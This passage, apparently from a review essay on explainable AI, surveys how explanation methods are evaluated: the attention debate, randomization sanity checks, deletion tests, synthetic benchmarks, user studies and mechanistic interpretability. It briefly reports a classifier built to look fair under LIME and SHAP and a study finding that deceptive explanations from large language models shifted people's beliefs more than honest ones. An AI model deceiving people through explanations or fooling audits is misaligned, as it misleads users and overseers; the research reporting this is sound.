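The samples are small, and recruitment was through mailing lists on explainability, so typical users may know even less about the methods. Relying on intuition is especially risky because it favors explanations that seem plausible. Someone who judged explanations this way for the newsgroup model that relied on the word "Posting" could easily have rejected the faithful one because it seemed strange.

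### The dispute over attention

An earlier dispute also started with a comparison of methods. Many language models include an attention mechanism, which gives each word in a text a weight. The model bases its output on a weighted average of its internal representations of the words. People often displayed these weights as an explanation of the model's output.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different output. They tested recurrent networks, which read a text in order, on tasks such as judging movie reviews and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. For these networks, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was below 0.5 on every dataset. For a simpler model that processes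 each word separately, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would produce nearly the same output. In one negative review, the model gave most attention to the word "waste", but they found weights that focused on "was" instead and left the output essentially unchanged. In some cases, such as when a network recognized diabetes from a few telling words in a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the output.

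Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original outputs while using different attention. This worked, but on most datasets the weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had without affecting the outputs.

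Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights carried useful information by giving them to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On movie reviews, this model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On notes about anemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. They also found that two news datasets could not settle the question, because a model that weighted every word equally did almost as well as one with learned weights.

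The experiments conflict less than the titles do, since both teams found that quite different weights can lead to the same output. Jain and Wallace concluded that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, not "*the* explanation", and that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account that may not be faithful. Under that definition, the existence of alternative weights doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, and people would have to judge how plausible the weights are. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternatives are a problem if an explanation has to be faithful.

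More experiments of this kind can't settle whether an output may have several correct explanations. Requiring a single explanation seems too strict, since two rocks can hit a window together when either alone would have broken it. But Jain and Wallace had another good reason for caution, which is that in a recurrent network, the representation at "was" can already contain information about "waste". An attention weight therefore belongs to a position in the text and not simply to the word there. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate never proved or disproved that attention is interpretable, and that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

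### Randomizing the model

We can also test whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways to do this. The first replaces a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checks whether the saliency map changes. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, which the network can memorize but which have no real relationship to the images. If a method gives the same map after a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, the paper argues, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

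Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients in a late layer to highlight regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which resembles the gradient method but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after much of the network was random, but the ranking of pixels changed completely when it took the sign of their scores into account. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produced maps strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods. People who judge maps by eye can therefore mistake an outline of the input for an explanation of the network.

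*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that doesn't modify the gradient calculation was sensitive to random parameters. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the tests.

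Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two more fundamental criticisms. First, a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. Gradients tend to be noisy, which helps them pass. Second, randomizing the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers filter out the flat surface of a lake, the lake still has little effect on the output after randomization. A faithful map should therefore keep assigning it low relevance, but the test can lower a method's score for this similarity.

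Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should depend on the model's parameters, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when those parameters are randomized. Their objection seems right. The test can expose a method that is insensitive to what the network learned, but a larger change isn't necessarily better. They also found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on this test, clearly beat plain and integrated gradients in a deletion test.

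### Deleting important features

A deletion test removes features in the order that an explanation method ranks them and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the top features are removed first and slowly when the bottom ones are. On images, researchers call this pixel flipping.

As with Shapley values, the model can't run with a feature missing, so the tester has to choose a replacement. Suppose a model calculates Jack's risk score as his heart rate plus four times his temperature in Celsius, giving 120 + 4 × 37 = 268.

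| | Heart rate | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Jack's value | 120 | 37 |
| Average patient's value | 75 | 37 |
| Fall in score if 0 replaces Jack's value | 120 | 148 |
| Fall in score if the average replaces it | 45 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 120 | 148 |
| SHAP with marginal averages | 45 | 0 |

Replacing values with zero makes temperature matter more, so gradient × input scores better, while replacing them with averages makes heart rate matter more, so SHAP scores better. Each method scores better when the test removes features the way the method assumes. The test can show whether a chosen kind of importance has been calculated accurately, but not whether it was the right kind to choose.

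Zero is a silly replacement in this example because no living patient has a temperature of 0°C. The choice is harder with images. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) considers options that include an average color, a patch from another image and a realistic filling that an image generator matches to the surroundings. Choosing among these corresponds to choosing between marginal and conditional averages in SHAP, so the test depends on the same dispute about definitions that it was supposed to settle.

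The choice has large effects. Blücher and colleagues ranked integrated gradients, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance scores back through a network.

| Replacement | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from another image | Most important first | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients |
| Patch from another image | Least important first | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
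| Generated filling | Most important first | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Generated filling | Least important first | Integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of these tests and last in the other two, so someone could promote or dismiss it by choosing which test to report.

Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders of removal by measuring the gap between their curves. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of replacing features. It improves image benchmarks, but it doesn't remove the dependence on definitions in every case. In Jack's example, the combined measure still ranks gradient × input higher when removed features are replaced with zeros, and SHAP higher when they are replaced with averages.

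### Planting the answer

If researchers create the data themselves, they know which features matter. Gjølbye and colleagues did this by adding artificial lesions to brain scans. Several newer benchmarks use the same idea:

- Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated pictures of imaginary birds. They can remove one part of a bird and see how the model's output changes.
- Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides software that hides a short signal in a longer background series and records where it is. One of its scores is the share of a method's total importance that falls inside the right window.
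- *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some shapes are very small, which penalizes methods that highlight large blobs.
- *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables of 5,000 cases with 20 features. In the simplest version, five features determine the category and the other fifteen are noise.

These tests share a weakness that is easiest to see in *AGOP-IxG*, where the correct scores come from the formula that generated the categories rather than from the network being explained. The network categorized about 92% of the test cases correctly in the simplest version and about 84% in a version where features interact, so it had learned something different from the formula. A method that faithfully described the network could lose points for reflecting the network's mistakes. The benchmark leaves out the cases that the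 network got wrong, but the network could have got the rest right for reasons that differ from the formula. A model may also benefit from a suppressor variable that the answer key marks as irrelevant.

The answer key also depends on how importance is defined. *AGOP-IxG* defines a feature's true score as the gradient of the formula times the feature's distance from its average, and the method it proposes is also a version of gradient × input. Even complete knowledge of a model wouldn't remove the need to choose a definition, as the two pairs of Shapley values in the instrument example showed.

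*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for tabular data because many define the right answer independently of the model, while others work only for particular explanation techniques. One way to address the first problem is to derive the answer from the model's behavior, as Hesse and colleagues do when they remove part of a bird from an image. The resulting test is still a deletion test, but with more natural images.

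Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) applied ten metrics to five methods for explaining how models classify satellite and similar images. The metrics covered faithfulness, robustness, complexity, the location of the highlighted regions and the effects of randomization. Using many metrics at once evaluates a method more fully, but someone still has to decide which qualities matter for the task.

### Error rates and severe tests

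Watson objects that even if a benchmark shows that a method usually works, Jack has only one explanation and needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. His diagnosis comes from a model with a known accuracy, but LIME and SHAP usually come with no error rate.

Watson takes his standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that we have evidence for a claim only if it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have found the claim false if it were. If the claim is that heart rate affected Jack's diagnosis, a severe test would have a low chance of supporting it when heart rate had no effect (a type I error) and a low chance of missing the effect when there was one (a type II error).

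Watson thinks the lack of such tests does particular harm in two situations. One is when a model's output curves sharply near the case in question. Users of LIME generally don't learn how large a neighborhood its weighted sum covers or how well the sum fits there. For the model f(z) = z³ − 4z and a case at z = 0, a straight line through the outputs at equal distances on either side has a slope of −3 at a distance of 1, 0 at a distance of 2 and 5 at a distance of 3. The same feature can therefore seem to lower the output, have no effect on it or raise it. Watson would like to see how each weight and its standard error change as the neighborhood grows.

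Strong correlation between features also makes it hard to tell which one the model relied on. Watson cites researchers who deliberately built a racist classifier that looked fair in both LIME and SHAP. Reporting error rates would not stop people from doing this, but large uncertainties would give an auditor a reason to look further.

Watson credits a few methods with trying to meet this standard. One is anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues. An anchor is a rule such as "if heart rate is above 110, the model diagnoses the disease". Among rules that hold for at least a chosen share of similar cases, the program looks for the one that covers the most cases. Jack's doctor would know how often the rule fails and where it applies. Watson concedes that such methods often need a lot of extra computation and that their guarantees may depend on convenient assumptions.

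*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers an approach based on random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result from a language model with random parameters. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, predicted better than chance whether movie reviews were positive, although the model had learned nothing.

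The proposed remedy is to run the same explanation method on the trained network and on many random versions of it, and to accept a finding only if it is stronger than nearly all the results from the random versions. With 20 random versions, a finding that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made other effects look much smaller.

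This turns Adebayo and colleagues' idea into a test with a known rate of false positives. Binder and colleagues' warning still applies, because a partly random network may keep some of the original's behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing against several kinds of network, including partly trained ones and ones with only one block of layers randomized, and notes that each comparison tests something different. It also asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors.

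The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may all beat the random networks, as the two sets of attention weights might. The test also controls only one of the two error rates that Watson cares about. To estimate how often a method misses a real effect, researchers would need networks whose effects they already know, and planting an effect in the data doesn't guarantee that a network learns it.

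## Studies of people who use explanations

An explanation method could pass every computational test and still be useless to Jack's doctor. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test them with people. Most XAI researchers don't do this, although estimates of how many do vary widely.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" close to a term such as "AI". They found 18,254 papers, of which only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read all 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation and 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had one.

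This figure is probably too low. The narrower search required a word such as "user" or "human" shortly before a word from a list that included "evaluation", "test" and "interview" but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes papers that may not need a test with users, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries. The search left out workshop papers, reviews and papers in other languages. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

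Surveys of leading AI conferences have found higher shares of papers with user studies. According to Suh and colleagues, an earlier survey of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues found that one in five tested explanations with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 papers they surveyed. The share therefore depends heavily on which papers researchers count, but in all three surveys most papers had no evidence from users.

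Even the 128 evaluations were not all informative. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many asked little more than whether participants found the output explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative. Many also tested students instead of the pilots or doctors the explanations were meant to help. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) attributes the shortage of tests in which experts do real tasks mainly to the resources such tests require.

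Researchers also have to decide what counts as helping. An explanation might help Jack's doctor predict the model's output for other patients, notice when the model is wrong, or make better diagnoses, or it might just make the doctor feel more satisfied. It can have one of these effects without the others.

### Predicting the model's output

Páez's account of understanding suggests testing whether people can predict what a model would do in a new case. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with few features but were no more willing to follow these models' predictions. Showing people too much of a model's workings could also overload them and lead them to follow its mistakes.

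In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether explanations can teach people how a system works. They asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which fictional people should claim Social Security, the US public pension, and compared their answers with those of an online calculator. Participants practiced on ten scenarios, then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, everyone saw the calculator's answer after each scenario. A third saw only that answer, a third also got a real explanation, and a third also got a placebo explanation, which sounds like an explanation but adds no information.

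In one scenario, the best age to file was 70. The placebo explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The real explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
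| Real | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had seen real explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than those who had seen placebos. They also made smaller errors than people who had seen no explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. They did earn significantly more than that group in bonuses for accuracy.

The real explanations probably helped because they contained a rule that people could apply to the next case, which is what Buijsman requires of an explanation. However, the researchers wrote them by hand, knowing how the calculator worked, so the experiment shows that a good explanation can teach people something, but not that an XAI method can produce one.

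### Satisfaction and trust

Shymanski and colleagues also asked participants how satisfied they were with the AI agent that gave the explanations. The placebo group and the real-explanation group were equally satisfied, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey alone would have given the researchers no reason to prefer the real explanations.

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copy machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information to the request.

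In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad. One group got no explanations. Another got placebos, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The last group read that the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten in each of the other groups did. People also reported similar trust with placebos and real explanations, and mostly less with none.

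The study's groups of ten were too small to establish much, and all the participants had a background in IT. The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the "real" explanations were made up.

Other experiments show that explanations don't always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations lowered people's reported trust in a classifier that was 97% accurate, but made no difference for one that was 3% accurate, which people distrusted anyway. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some got an AI prediction with a "bogus" explanation, one that was plausible but unfaithful. Fewer people followed the AI when they got these explanations than when they got none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.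 Placebo explanations may work best when people have little else to base a decision on, although these studies differ in too many ways to confirm that.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a larger placebo test in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but used language models in place of human readers. The language models judged the likely size of the errors in another model's predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. They already had the SHAP values and general accuracy figures, and adding a well-written explanation changed the share of correct judgments from 42% to 39%, not a significant difference. Across the experiments, the explanations raised the language models' confidence, and a placebo test suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. This is a good reason to run the experiment with people, who may respond differently.

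### Spotting the model's errors

Explanations are supposed to help people notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized study, published in *JAMA*, of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For six of the nine patients, they also saw a model's prediction. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each explanation was a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

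Some of the models were deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

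| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did a lot of damage, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected participants to notice the problem, because they had made the explanations show clearly that the model relied entirely on areas unrelated to the illness.

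One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected a model's prediction, but not how the model used them. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone has to guess that the model is estimating the patient's age and using it to predict pneumonia. The sentence "this model predicts pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over" might have worked much better, but the study didn't test explanations of that kind. The study was also an online survey, and doctors may be more careful with patients in front of them.

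Explanations can even make errors harder to spot. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who rated items alone with people who had various kinds of AI assistance. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgments together with its evidence and reasoning had odds of being right roughly half those of unassisted people. People who saw only its overall judgment, or only assistance that left its judgments out, also did worse than unassisted people, but not significantly. This suggests that an argument for a wrong answer can make that answer more persuasive.

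### Making better decisions

People often make better decisions with AI, but the improvement may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. To separate their effects, researchers need to compare people who see the prediction alone with people who see both. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by revealing the information in stages, and concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

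When researchers test whether an explanation helps people more than the model's prediction alone, the added benefit is often small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with saliency maps as well. The gain from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 people without medical expertise understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation.

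*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and small studies can easily miss a real benefit. Even so, it makes it hard to claim that explanations generally help clinicians or that they never do.

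The same review shows why researchers shouldn't assume that more trust means success. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four studies, reduced them in three and had no effect in three. In two of the three studies where trust fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so people were right to trust it less.

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, explanations did help people without medical training to understand radiology reports. Their decisions were more likely to match the experts' answers when the AI gave an explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that explanations could also improve performance on decisions about tutoring, particularly for novices. Like most people in the Social Security experiment, these participants knew little about the subject, so an explanation could teach them something about it as well as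 about the model, while experienced neurosurgeons had less to learn. But inexperience can't account for all of the benefit, because explanations also improved clinicians' performance in five of the 13 medical studies.

Another possibility is that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether an output is correct, an idea that *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) takes from earlier research. If a model reports pneumonia and points to a shadow on the lung, the doctor can examine the shadow, but a score of 0.4 for heart rate gives the doctor nothing to examine. This could also explain why the heatmaps in Jabbour's study did so little. They gave participants a reason to doubt the biased model, but a highlighted bone doesn't help them decide whether the patient has pneumonia.

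### Data scientists and their tools

Patients and doctors may struggle with explanations because they don't know how models work, so Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, who understand them. They gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 in 1994, with a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so people can read each curve separately.

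The researchers had planted problems in the data and in the questions they asked. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One participant who saw the jump commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available.

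Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the tools' real charts, and the others saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as willing to deploy it and no more likely to say something was wrong with the model or the tool. About two thirds of all participants leaned toward deploying the model.

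People using the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than people using SHAP read theirs. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models. The two tools explained different models, but the models were about equally accurate. People could still misread a readable model, as did the participant who thought the jump at 38 made sense.

The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that many people also choose tools that don't fit their aims. About 59% wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data, but 71% used feature attribution, which mainly explains the model rather than the world the data describe. Those who used it named 16 different techniques. To check explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Only 12% ran user studies.

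Moshkovitz and colleagues blame researchers for not formulating the problem clearly, which leaves practitioners to work out what a method is for. The survey is consistent with this, since 44% of respondents had difficulty explaining their results to end users and 38% struggled to fit explanations into their work. But it doesn't rule out simpler causes, such as poor training or badly designed charts. Several of Kaur and colleagues' participants, for example, were confused by poorly labeled numbers.

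### Explanation as a process

In most of these studies, people receive one explanation and then have to act on it. Watson thinks this reflects the whole field's mistake of emphasizing the product of explanation over the process. Most methods deliver a finished output, such as a chart or a list of scores. When people explain things to each other, the listener can ask follow-up questions, and a good answer depends on what the listener already knows. If Jack learns from a bar chart that his heart rate determined the diagnosis, he may want to know whether the model took his medication into account, but he can't find that out from the chart.

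MYCIN's users could ask it questions about its rules in the 1970s, but later systems have rarely allowed this. Afroogh and colleagues, who argue for abandoning post-hoc explanation for users, cite an analysis by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted the systems' explanations into seven categories, ranging from basic features of the input to an interactive process that adapts to the user. The interactive category helped people most in making sense of a system, but developers used it least. Afroogh and colleagues take this as evidence against trying to explain black boxes, but it seems at least as good a reason to build explanations that people can question.

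*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* uses a formal argument to show why a fixed set of techniques causes trouble. Someone's uncertainty about a prediction is ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the output and φ is the gap in the person's understanding, including why they want to fill it. Different techniques answer different questions, so only some of them, the set E\*(ω), can fill this gap. But people think of their question in ordinary words, whereas the software requires somebody to pick a technique, ê. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique can't answer the question:

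ê ∉ E\*(ω)

Suppose Jack wonders whether he would still have received the diagnosis if he had rested before the nurse measured his heart rate. A counterfactual explanation could show him what the model would have done with a lower heart rate, but a SHAP chart could not. If the software offers "SHAP" and "counterfactual" as buttons, he has to already know the difference to choose the right one. Often a developer has already chosen for him, without knowing what he will ask.

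Most of the paper's argument follows from how XAI methods and interfaces work. Its weakest premise is the empirical claim that people can't reliably match their questions to techniques. This claim is consistent with what data scientists told Krishna and colleagues about how they chose between conflicting explanations, but the paper suggests testing it directly.

The proposed solution is a language model that takes Jack's question in ordinary words and chooses a technique. This would spare him from learning the terminology, but the model could misunderstand him, and he might not notice. To address this, the paper suggests that the system could ask what he wants to know before it chooses. The paper doesn't test the idea with users.

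There is some evidence that a more conversational system could lead people to rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who used explanation interfaces felt they understood the system better and trusted it more, but also over-relied on it. People who trusted the system more were more willing to accept its correct advice and less willing to reject its wrong advice, and the two effects roughly canceled out. By contrast, people who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions. A conversation may therefore need to improve what people can do as well as how well informed they feel.

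### When usefulness and truth come apart

A study of users can't establish that an explanation is true, even if it measures how good their decisions are instead of how satisfied they are. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 73% of patients correctly and a model diagnoses 90% correctly. Any text that persuades the doctor to accept all of the model's diagnoses will raise the doctor's accuracy to 90%. The study would show this large benefit even if the text came from a medical textbook and had nothing to do with what the model computed.

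The risk is greater when the source of the explanation is persuasive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, their internal picture of how something works. They recognize the danger that false explanations can fit too. They describe a doctor who follows an AI model's flawed advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, even though the AI model doesn't actually work that way.

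A faithful explanation can also fail to help. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A doctor might similarly underestimate the accuracy of the model that corrects a reading for instrument error. In Jabbour's study, the heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but most of the loss in the clinicians' accuracy remained.

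## Language models as a test case

Suppose Jack's hospital replaces its diagnostic model with a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The doctor enters Jack's record and asks for a diagnosis and the reasons for it. The model produces a fluent paragraph about Jack's heart rate and temperature. The paragraph is much easier to read than a list of SHAP scores, but it may have little to do with how the model reached the diagnosis.

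Researchers can also look for an explanation inside the network. With LIME and SHAP, they change a model's inputs and observe its outputs, whereas in mechanistic interpretability they try to work out what the network's parts do and how those parts combine to produce an output. Afroogh and colleagues note that the logic uncovered this way may itself be complex.

### Features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, the model's state at each token is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers look for features in these activations. The simplest account in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as a match between something inside the model and an outside condition that the model uses in its task. Early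 work on image networks suggested that single neurons could represent "red" or "vertical edge". In larger models, one neuron often takes part in many features, so researchers now mostly look for patterns across many neurons.

A common tool for interpreting a language model's activations is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns in a large set. Its training doesn't require the patterns to mean anything to people, so someone has to name each one afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

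A circuit is a connected part of the network, running from inputs to an output, that researchers hold responsible for some behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas seemed to become active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

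This comes close to what Woodward asks of an explanation, since it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes an intermediate step. However, Lindsey and colleagues found the features in a substitute network, which they trained to imitate Claude using more readable parts. Šekrst and Geld point out that a substitute can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. The intervention reduces this worry, because Claude itself answered "Sacramento", but the features still belong to the substitute. The analysis also took a lot of human effort for a single prompt.

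### How many explanations fit one network

Such an experiment may find only one of several explanations of an answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into simpler steps in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

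Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that consistently matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. There were about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR, out of 56 that a network of this depth could implement, and looked for groups of neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

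The algorithm-first search relies on a swapping test. Suppose an algorithm's first step is to check whether at least one input is 1, and we think certain neurons carry the result. With inputs 1 and 0, the network outputs 1. We run it again with inputs 0 and 0, copy the activations of those neurons, and insert them into the run with 1 and 0. The algorithm would now find that neither input is 1 and output 0. If those neurons carry the result, the network should output 0 too. Researchers call the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree the interchange intervention accuracy. All 159 matches scored 100%.

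One tiny network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible by the researchers' definition. The total is a little misleading, because the same algorithm in a different part of the network counts as a different explanation, and so does a circuit that differs by one connection. But these counting rules don't explain why two different algorithms both passed the swapping test perfectly. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

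Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

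These networks are much smaller than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear in larger networks, but say that someone would need to show why. Retraining caused the unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues found, whereas here several explanations fit the same unchanged network.

### When any algorithm fits

The swapping test applies causal abstraction, which holds that an algorithm describes a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that a change to one has the same effect as the matching change to the other. The steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons, so researchers first use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, and then look for the steps in that list. Most studies allow only linear maps, which roughly speaking rotate the activations, but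 the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction and proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. Since each activation then identifies its input, a flexible enough map can work out what the algorithm would do with that input and pick an activation that gives the right output, which means that the algorithm is running in the map rather than in the network.

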